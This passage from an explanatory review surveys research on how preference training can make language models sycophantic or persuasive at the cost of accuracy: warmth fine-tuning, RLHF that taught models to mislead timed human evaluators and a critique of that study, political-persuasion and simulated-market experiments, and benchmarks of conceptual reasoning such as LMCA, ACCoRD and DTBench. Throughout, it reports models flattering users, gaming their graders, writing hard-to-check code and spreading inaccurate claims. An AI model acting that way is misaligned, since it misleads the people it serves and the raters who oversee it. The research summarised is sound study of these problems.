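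The study doesn't show that preference training caused the default behaviour. Batista and Griffiths list several possible causes, including that the chatbot may have taken a stated guess as a request for supporting examples. The task is also abstract and low-stakes. Still, the same mechanism applies to conceptual questions. Someone developing an ethical theory needs the cases it handles badly. An assistant that supplies only cases the theory handles well may say nothing false, so a test of factual accuracy wouldn't detect the problem.

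### Training for warmth

A developer can cause some of the same damage without rewarding agreement. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They then trained five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer replies.

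The models trained to be warm made more mistakes than the originals on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. Their error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, although the paper's abstract highlights rises of 10 to 30 points. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

Fine-tuning of any kind can harm a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models performed about as well as the originals or better. Shorter answers didn't explain the result either. The most likely explanation is that human writing often combines warmth with a reluctance to contradict people, so a model trained on one also learns the other. But the cold and warm replies may have differed in other ways, and companies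 with more elaborate training may be able to separate the two traits.

The harmful data contained no deliberate errors and no ratings. Preference training could therefore make a model less accurate if raters prefer a friendly tone, even when nobody prefers inaccurate answers.

### Damaged reasoning or dishonest reporting

A sycophantic model may still be able to judge a question correctly, even if its answer agrees with a mistaken user. In that case, the user could get the model's real judgement by not revealing their own opinion. If training has damaged the judgement itself, asking neutrally won't help.

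Much of the evidence suggests that models still know the facts when they go along with a user's mistake. Sharma and colleagues chose 15 famous poems that every assistant in the test could attribute to the right poet. When users named the wrong poet, the assistants often analysed the poems under that name without correcting it. Batista and Griffiths summarise 2025 work by Wang and colleagues, who found that models agreed with users' wrong beliefs 63.7 per cent of the time on average. Wang and colleagues traced this to the later stages of a model's internal processing, where the user's opinion overrode facts that the model had learned.

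Assistants in the study by Sharma and colleagues also described the same argument more favourably when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and less favourably when the user claimed to dislike it. Claude 2, for example, called an argument strong when the user liked it and unconvincing when the user didn't. Users who wanted an assessment of the argument's merits got one that also reflected their own taste. The assistants were models from 2023, but few tests come closer to the skill at issue here.

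Sycophancy also affects mathematical reasoning. SycEval, a 2025 study that Batista and Griffiths also summarise, challenged models on mathematical and medical questions, and the models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in 14.7 per cent of cases. Shapira and colleagues cite work by Petrov and colleagues, who created the BrokenMath benchmark, as evidence of sycophancy in theorem proving, where a model may confidently "prove" a false statement because the user presented it as true.

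In the warmth experiments, the warm models also made more errors than the originals on plain factual questions where the user had expressed no belief. Simply telling users what they want to hear cannot explain those errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which suggests that they could still calculate. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that warmth changes how a model balances accuracy against other aims in open-ended conversation, but they don't know which features of a task trigger this change.

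The difference between judging badly and reporting dishonestly may disappear over a long argument, because a model that reasons in writing builds each step on what it has already written. If it accepts the user's false premise in the first paragraph to be agreeable, the later paragraphs can be logical and still lead to a wrong conclusion. Asking the question again without the premise would still help, but the user would have to know which premise to remove.

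### Better judges that may still defer

The main evidence against a general decline in judgement is the ranking by Cooper and colleagues, in which newer models usually judged critiques better than older ones. The ranking error fell from 0.146 for GPT-4o to 0.080 for GPT-5, and from 0.148 for Claude 3 Opus to 0.090 for Claude Opus 4.1.

If preference training seriously damaged these models' judgement, other improvements more than made up for it. The ranking can't show whether the models would have improved further without preference training. It also measures how well a model's marks match an expert's, not whether those marks change when a user says which side they are on, so a model could rank very high and still praise the user's own bad argument.

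Shapira and colleagues review earlier studies which found that sycophancy tends to increase with model size, while Cooper and colleagues found that larger models usually judge critiques better. Both findings can be true if larger models are better at recognising bad arguments and at working out what the user hopes to hear.

The 2026 studies do not show whether sycophancy is now falling. Cheng and colleagues compared models with people rather than with earlier versions of those models, and Batista and Griffiths tested a single model. The two sets of results also have no common scale, because the first study measured how often a model endorses someone's behaviour and the second measured how often people find a hidden rule. Showing a trend would require running the same test on successive models from the same developer.

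### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops preference training from making a model more sycophantic. The developer subtracts a penalty from the reward for any answer that endorses a user's false belief. In the example where flattery rose from 20 to 65 per cent, the right penalty is 0.5, which equals the reward advantage of flattery and keeps the rate at 20 per cent. The correction does not remove sycophancy that was already there.

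They did not try the penalty in training, although Papadatos and Freedman had earlier found that a similar one reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling. The penalty depends on reliably detecting agreement, which is difficult when a user only hints at an opinion or an answer endorses it by leaving things out. A model trained with the penalty may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

The penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, so developers have to know which beliefs are false. They can know this for trivia and medicine, but not for conceptual questions such as whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory. Penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict people who are right. Developers would instead need to judge whether the model's reasons justify its agreement, which requires a grader who can tell a sound argument from an appealing one.

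## How rewarding persuasion yields convincing wrong arguments

A grader who can't tell a sound argument from an appealing one causes problems even when the model isn't sycophantic. The model can contradict the user from the first sentence and still score well by persuading them.

The remedies for sycophancy, such as hiding one's opinion from the model, don't protect someone who starts with no opinion and is persuaded by a well-made argument for the wrong answer.

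### What a hurried rater rewards

Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters approve 70 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones, or 55 per cent overall. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 65 per cent of them, overall approval rises to 67.5 per cent. To get the same rise from accuracy alone, the model would have to be right about 92 per cent of the time.

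The incentive to be right also shrinks as training goes on. At the start, replacing a wrong answer with a right one raises the chance of approval by 30 percentage points. Once the wrong answers have become more convincing, the same replacement raises it by only 5 points. With an expert who approved 95 per cent of right answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones, the gain would be 90 points.

Raters with little time or knowledge have to rely on signs of quality they can see at a glance. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier findings that people approve flawed answers that are assertive or long. If a model states a date flatly instead of admitting doubt, the rater gets no hint of where to look for a mistake. Selective evidence persuades for a similar reason. A quotation can be genuine and support the answer, but only someone who knows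 the rest of the document will notice what the model left out.

Extra detail can also hide a mistake. Suppose an answer contains one false claim and the rater has time to check three claims at random. If the answer makes ten claims, the rater misses the false one 70 per cent of the time. Adding twenty true claims raises that to 90 per cent.

### A test with timed evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether preference training makes models better at convincing people of wrong answers. They used two tasks with known answers, so they could compare people's verdicts with the truth.

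In the reading task, the model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes). For each question, it chose between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct if it passed every test for that problem, and problems had 34 tests on average.

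The researchers trained small models with about 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on arguments about similar questions, and the other learned from users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. For the programming task, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. They based this on a pilot study in which people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

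Human evaluators then judged answers the models gave before and after this training, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 people experienced in such work had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Mistaken verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
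|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong. In one version of the reading task, evaluators ended up making more mistakes than they would have by tossing a coin.

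Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort doesn't explain the mistakes.

The evaluators' comments suggest why they accepted wrong answers. In the reading task, both the original model and the trained one invented evidence, but the original's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the trained model's included plausible statistics and quotations. The original also sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, while the trained model defended one answer throughout and made reasoning errors that were harder to spot.

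In programming, the trained model wrote code that was harder to read. On one problem, its program passed 32.6 per cent of the official tests, while the original model's passed 58.1 per cent. Evaluators found the fault in the original model's program because its structure was clear. They couldn't follow the trained model's program, so they relied on three tests of their own, and it passed all three.

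### What the reward model could not see

Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and disagreed in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. In the reading task, the reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the passage. Without the passage, they couldn't check an answer and could reward only how an argument sounded.

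The model in training saw little of the passage either. The code cut the text so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question, according to a check with GPT-4o. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the trained model chose the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question. It had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it could still learn to write better arguments for its guesses.

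They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer Llama that can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. In the original experiment it had fallen from about 52 to about 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

The missing text doesn't fully explain the original result, although Chandna and colleagues blame it entirely. In their control run, which left the text out again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the new instructions must therefore have made some difference too.

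Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, to reflect the conditions under which real people evaluate answers. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's paper had not mentioned this, and readers could reasonably have taken the training for a normal attempt to produce a good model.

The results from the human evaluators still stand. Chandna and colleagues ran no human study, and they repeated only one of the three training set-ups. People did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, even with the passage in front of them. However, the reading experiment now shows only that this can happen when the grader has no access to the evidence, not that ordinary preference training causes it.

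The programming result is harder to assess. Its reward came from running real tests, so it did not depend on a reward model that lacked the relevant text. But the experiment's code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, a limit that may itself have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat this training with the faults corrected. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but question how far the experiment shows models acting on it when developers train them on the judgements of paid raters.

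The faulty experiment may be a better guide to conceptual questions than the corrected one. Someone rating an essay on an unfamiliar philosophical debate can read all of it and still not know that it ignores the standard reply. The comparison isn't perfect, because the rater can at least see the essay's premises and inferences. But a developer couldn't settle the question by adding any passage to the reward model's input.

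### Choosing replies that change minds

Researchers have also rewarded persuasion directly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers told each model which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group.

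The researchers also used a model with web search to check 466,769 of the models' factual claims. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate.

To make the models more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, using 56,283 earlier conversations to teach it to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This method, called best-of-N sampling, does not change the model that writes the replies.

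With two Llama models, this selection increased the persuasive effect by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. It made the smaller Llama (8 billion parameters) at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It had much less effect on models that companies had already trained extensively, perhaps because those models' candidate replies were more alike.

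Accuracy fell more between two versions of GPT-4o. The one from March 2025 was 3.50 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 percentage points lower. OpenAI has not published enough about how it trained them to show whether it rewarded persuasion, so this comparison shows only that one version of a model can be more persuasive and less accurate than another.

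Instructions had a similar effect. The researchers tried eight persuasive strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Presenting many facts and pieces of evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

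Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effects of the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. They also made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16.0 per cent of them inaccurate, for the average combination. A participant would therefore have encountered six or seven inaccurate claims in a conversation instead of about one.

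### More claims than an expert can make

Part of the same team later compared models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The humans included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and champion debaters. The models changed opinions more than any of these groups did, and beat the debaters by 4.6 points even though the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance.

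These results also show that persuasion can differ greatly from sycophancy. Among participants who initially opposed the assigned position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders.

The models' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers restricted the models to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Confident wording does not explain the advantage, since the models used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, though they also hedged less.

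Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of conversations that differed in who or what did the persuading. The number of checkable claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect between groups, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. These correlations between group averages don't show why more claims persuade. People may add up the reasons, or a longer list may be more likely to contain the one reason that matters to them. They may also take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case, which would be a poor reason to change their minds.

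Participants showed almost no ability to detect inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. If people like these rated answers for training, their ratings would do little to discourage false claims.

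Their immediate reactions would also be a poor measure of lasting effects. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

As a group, the models were more persuasive than the human persuaders. Some were also more accurate on average, while others were far less accurate. A model can evidently be more persuasive than an expert without being less truthful, but participants' opinions did little to reward truthfulness.

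### Competing for customers, voters and attention

A developer might reward success with an audience instead of measuring persuasion directly. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tried this in three simulated markets. Their models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

The audience was 20 fictional characters, all played by GPT-4o mini. For each product, candidate or article, the model being trained wrote two messages, and the characters commented on both and chose one. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the message most characters preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the characters' comments. The characters saw the messages but not the source material, so they couldn't tell whether a feature in a pitch was made up.

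El and Zou trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared messages from the trained and original models, using GPT-4o to look for misrepresentation and disinformation. The table shows their results for the training that included comments, which was usually more successful.

| Task and model | Contests won against the original | Messages with false or misleading content, before and after |
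|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

False or misleading content increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing where the news article had reported at least 78. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements also rose, from 26.7 to 29.9 per cent for Qwen and from 23.0 to 25.0 per cent for Llama.

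El and Zou's headline figures make these changes sound larger than they are. The 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media is Qwen's increase from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of posts. El and Zou also pair a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different versions of the training. The "increase in sales" means that simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitch about 56 per cent of the time.

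Success and dishonesty are also less closely linked than those pairings suggest. Misrepresentation rose in Qwen's sales pitches even though they hardly became more popular, and disinformation fell in Llama's social media posts while their popularity grew.

El and Zou tested one of the gains with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent. This is close to the simulated result, but the test covered only one model and one task. It is unknown whether real voters and readers would have rewarded the same changes, and a model trained on the choices of a single small language model may partly have learned preferences specific to that model.

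### When persuasion and accuracy part company

False claims don't seem to make models more persuasive. In one 2025 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Across all conditions, they found no evidence that inaccurate claims added to persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. The false claims look more like a by-product of making many claims.

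If so, a developer could check each reply for accuracy before rewarding its persuasiveness, and the model might remain almost as persuasive with true claims in place of false ones. This would work best where many true claims support the model's position. A model defending a weak position will run out of good evidence sooner, and models used for political persuasion or sales are assigned their position in advance.

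A model that can choose its own conclusion can also become more convincing by picking the answer with better support. Rewarding persuasion could then improve accuracy, provided the grader accepts true answers more readily than false ones. The corrected reading experiment is consistent with this. Once the model and the reward model could both read the passage, training on a reward learned from human preferences made the model right more often.

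Training models to imitate successful persuaders also need not harm accuracy. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained the two Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 percentage points. Persuasion rose by only 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

Rewarding truth alone has a drawback too. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models only for correct answers and programs, correctness improved and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it had before. But the model's explanations in the reading task were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure. A right answer is of limited use if people can't recognise it as right, so developers have good reason to want some persuasiveness as well.

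Fact-checking would catch only some of the errors in conceptual arguments. The critique that misread the premise about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, for example, contains no date or statistic to look up. An argument can also consist entirely of true statements that don't support its conclusion. Wen and colleagues describe a few subtle fallacies of this kind in the reading task, but the accuracy measurements in the political and market experiments covered factual claims, not the inferences drawn from them.

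## Measuring the quality of arguments without an answer key

Catching a bad inference requires grading the argument itself, and conceptual questions have no agreed conclusion to grade it against. Cooper and colleagues built LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) on the idea that experts who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on how good an argument is in context. They collect texts that take a position, gather critiques of each, and have experts rate the critiques. A model then rates the same critiques, and its score depends on how well its ratings match the experts'.

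Experts are more likely to agree if they judge different qualities of an argument separately. For example, Bob's objection about infinite well-being is hard to answer but doesn't affect the everyday use of utilitarianism. The objection that utilitarianism sometimes recommends acts most people find wrong, such as killing one person to save five, challenges the core of the theory but relies on intuitions that a utilitarian may reject. People on both sides could accept these descriptions while disagreeing about which objection is better.

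### Positions, critiques and seven ratings

Positions range from one-line claims to essays of many pages. The version of the dataset in the September 2025 paper has 951 critiques of 442 positions. By August 2026 it had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. In the 2025 version, the largest group of positions came from books, followed by magazines, blogs and online forums. They cover ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Language models wrote about half of the critiques.

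Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What the expert judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique states is true |
| Clarity | Whether a reader who makes an effort can pin down what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing to the argument |
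| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one objection |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Multiplying centrality by strength gives the extent to which the critique refutes the position. A product of 0.25 means someone who had found the position completely convincing should lose a quarter of their confidence in it. The expert starts from this product and adjusts for insight, clarity, errors and padding to reach the overall rating.

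Suppose the position is that Z is true if either X or Y is true, that X and Y each have an independent 50 per cent chance of being true, and that Z is therefore 75 per cent likely. A critique that completely disproves X lowers the probability of Z to 50 per cent, a third less than before. The critique has a strength of 1 and a centrality of about 1/3, so their product is also about 1/3.

Real critiques are less clear-cut. One position in the dataset is that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, is good partly because it lets voters express their preferences honestly without thinking strategically. In the critique's example, Alice likes candidate A slightly more than B and hates C. Voting for both A and B seems the most honest choice, but if she is sure C will lose, she should vote only for A. Four experts rated this critique.

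| Expert | Centrality | Strength | Product | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The strength ratings are far apart, but the overall ratings are close. An expert who reads the critique as an attack on approval voting in general will call it central but weak, while one who reads it as an attack on the claim about strategy will call it strong but less central. Cooper and colleagues found this ambiguity so common that they score models only on the product of centrality and strength. All four experts gave the critique at least 0.96 for correctness, but its overall rating was low because it damages only one of several arguments for approval voting.

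The rubric gives no credit for several features that can persuade a hurried reader. Stating an objection more confidently doesn't raise its strength, nor does adding other objections that fail. Reporting that most philosophers reject a view earns no strength. A complaint that the position ignores the complexities of the issue counts as dead weight unless the critique names those complexities.

### Where Claude Opus 4 went wrong about Aunt Dahlia

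The full ratings of the faulty Aunt Dahlia critique, which finds an "ought" in the premise about her beliefs, show where the experts and the model disagreed.

| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Correctness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Expert 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expert 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

The experts and the model also agreed that the critique was perfectly clear, contained nothing unnecessary and stuck to a single issue. The critique is wrong even though it has these qualities and addresses the right target.

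Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning that the premise only describes a belief, but then concluded that the premise "smuggles in" a moral claim through the content of that belief, as if reporting a belief meant endorsing it. It also wrote that hidden "oughts" are a well-known fault in arguments of this kind, which is true and may explain why the critique looked right.

Cooper and colleagues list this among Opus 4's largest errors on the dataset but consider it a typical kind of mistake, because the model reached a wrong conclusion without much thought. They found that models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some of these mistakes when the prompt included examples of the task.

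### How far the experts agree

Experts first rate a critique without seeing anyone else's ratings. If their overall ratings differ widely, they discuss it. An expert who has overlooked something, such as another way to read the position, may then add a revised rating and explain the change. The original rating stays in the dataset so researchers can see how much the discussion changed the ratings.

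Most large disagreements between experts concerned how to read a text or how much detail a critique needs. One position, for example, is that choosing an embryo because it will be deaf is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it makes a particular person worse off, and the choice can't make the child worse off because the child would otherwise never have existed. Many people find this view attractive at first, but philosophers have raised serious objections to it. An expert who takes the objections into account will rate the critique lower than one who doesn't, and the critique itself doesn't show which approach is right. The experts tried to balance the two approaches but did not always agree on how.

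In the test where up to six experts rated the same 52 critiques, discussion resolved all but three of the large disagreements. One was over a critique of the claim that poverty doesn't reduce freedom because only other people's actions can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and says it is odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Overall ratings ran from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling each expert found the comparison. Another disagreement was over a critique of a proposal for compulsory ethnic mixing of neighbourhoods. The critique says people have a right to choose where they live. Ratings ran from 0.13 to 0.70, and the experts could not agree on whether the proposal had already taken such an obvious objection into account.

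Cooper and colleagues measured the remaining differences with a weighted average over the seven dimensions, in which the overall rating counts for half. The experts' ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.081 to 0.127 before discussion and by 0.058 to 0.069 after it. The ratings of GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 paper, differed by 0.169. This comparison favours the experts, because each expert's own ratings are part of the average. A fairer one uses the 209 critiques that both Emery Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld rated. Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139, and GPT-5's differed from them by 0.208.

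These figures show that the experts could apply the rubric consistently. They are weaker evidence that people who reject each other's conclusions can agree on how strong an argument is. Cooper and colleagues mention only one example of such agreement, a critique whose strength the experts largely agreed on even though they held opposite views about its conclusion. The raters are also a small group who know one another's work, so some of their agreement may come from shared training and assumptions. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results.

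Another weakness is the reliance on one person. Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques in the 2026 version, so a model gets credit for sharing her habits of judgement as well as for judging well. On the 52 test critiques, her ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.123 at first and by 0.077 after she rechecked most of them. Rechecking evidently removes a good deal of error, but most of the dataset hasn't had the same scrutiny as the test sample.

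Elsewhere in the dataset, Cooper rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the strongest model judges. This is an efficient way to find mistakes, but it could make the models look slightly better than they are, because it misses errors that she and the models both made. In the test sample, she felt that seeing the models' ratings added little to the benefit of checking again.

### From ratings to a score

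The obvious score for a model, the average squared difference between its ratings and the experts', rewards caution as well as judgement. Suppose a model sorts critiques into good (1) and bad (0) and is right 80 per cent of the time. Its average squared error is 0.20. If it made the same judgements but wrote 0.8 and 0.2 instead, the error would fall to 0.16. Cooper and colleagues found that only a few leading models did better on this measure than a rule that gave every critique the dataset's average overall rating, which was slightly above 0.3.

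The 2025 paper therefore uses the weighted pairwise ranking error introduced earlier, which compares only critiques of the same position. For each position, it is

error = (sum of |hᵢ − hⱼ| over the pairs that the model puts in the wrong order) / (number of pairs)

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the expert's overall ratings of the two critiques. If the model rates two critiques equally, half the difference counts. The final figure is the average over all positions.

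Suppose an expert gives three critiques 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a model gives them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2.

| Pair | Expert's difference | Model's order | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.4 | Wrong | 0.4 |
| First and third | 0.8 | Right | 0 |
| Second and third | 0.4 | Right | 0 |

The error is 0.4/3, or about 0.13. Someone guessing at random would get each pair wrong half the time, for an average error of about 0.27, twice the model's. In the 2025 paper, GPT-5 did about as well relative to guessing, with an error of 0.080 compared with 0.173 for random guessing.

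The ranking error ignores any position that has only one critique, which was true of 163 of the 442 positions in 2025. It also ignores how far apart the model places two critiques. The score on the current leaderboard, which Epoch AI republishes, uses this extra information. It is the Pearson correlation between the model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. The correlation is

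r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √[Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²]

where h is the experts' average rating, m is the model's rating, and a bar marks the mean over all critiques. It is high when the critiques that the model rates above its own average are the ones that the experts rate above theirs.

In the example, both means are 0.5. The expert's ratings differ from the mean by 0.4, 0 and −0.4, and the model's by 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3. The top of the fraction is 0.04 + 0 + 0.12 = 0.16, and the bottom is √(0.32 × 0.14), or about 0.21. The correlation is about 0.76, so the score is 76. A model that halved all its ratings would get the same score, so the measure doesn't penalise a model for giving lower ratings overall.

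Ratings also vary from one attempt to the next, so the LMCA evaluation has the model reason through each critique several times and averages the results (*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*).

Even a perfect judge wouldn't score 100, because the experts' ratings contain errors it couldn't predict. Cooper and colleagues estimate a ceiling of about 85, based on how closely the experts agree. If the errors are random, this means that about 28 per cent of the variation in the ratings is noise, since √(1 − 0.28) is about 0.85. A model could still exceed 85 by learning the main rater's peculiarities, so a score above the ceiling would not necessarily mean better judgement.

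Scores from the two versions of the dataset can't be compared directly. GPT-5's 2025 score of 0.080 measures error, so lower is better, and it is based on 856 pairs of critiques from the smaller version. The 2026 scores are correlations, so higher is better, and they are based on the larger version.

### Consistent beliefs

Two further tests do not use expert ratings of arguments. ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) measures whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences on conceptual issues are consistent with each other.

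Let A be the claim that some machines will be conscious by 2100, and B the claim that most philosophers will by then believe that some machines are conscious. A and B together can't be more probable than A alone, because A is true in every future in which both are true. Suppose one instance of a model puts A at 30 per cent and another instance of the same model puts A and B together at 35 per cent. We can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing anything about machine consciousness.

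*Revealed Rationality* (2026) connects such tests with a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. A set of probabilities is inconsistent exactly when someone could guarantee a profit by betting against it. The model in the example should be willing to pay 35p for a ticket that pays £1 if A and B are both true, and to sell for 30p a ticket that pays £1 if A is true. If it makes both trades, it starts 5p down and will lose at least that much whatever happens. If A and B are both true, the two payouts cancel out. If only A is true, it loses another £1, and if A is false, neither ticket pays.

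Language models wrote ACCoRD's nearly 14,000 constraints, which come in 18 types and require either probabilities or preference orderings as answers. After an automated check, Cooper and colleagues reviewed and approved 567 of them, and only these count towards their index.

A model can be consistent and completely wrong. If it were certain of a false moral theory and accepted every consequence, it could satisfy all 567 constraints. Cooper and colleagues mainly draw the opposite inference, that a model that contradicts itself on a set of questions shouldn't be trusted on them. *Latent Coherence* (2026) supports this inference. It tested whether seven leading models obey the law of total probability, under which the probability of A must equal the average of its probabilities with and without B, weighted by how likely B is. Persistent violations were a sign that the model was also wrong about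 the facts. Researchers can establish that link only where they know the truth, so applying it to ethics involves some extrapolation.

Passing one kind of consistency test doesn't guarantee passing another either. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested whether models' preferences change sensibly as the reasons for an option grow stronger, and found that a model with no circular preferences (such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) could still fail. ACCoRD's 18 types of constraint reduce this problem, but a high score still applies only to the kinds of consistency they cover.

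### Decision theory with an answer key

DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) tests reasoning about situations in which an agent's choice is evidence about the actions of similar agents, or of someone predicting the choice. The classic case is Newcomb's problem. You can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Philosophers have argued for decades about which choice is right.

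Some questions about the problem have definite answers. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, taking one box has an expected value of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, while taking both has an expected value of 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. The theory therefore recommends taking one box, and even people who reject the theory can agree that it does.

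According to Epoch AI, DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions with objectively correct answers. Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote most of them, and Cooper checked them all independently. Another 130 questions cover a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box, and do not count towards its score. Random guessing scores 40 per cent. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, scores 98 per cent, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish much between the best models.

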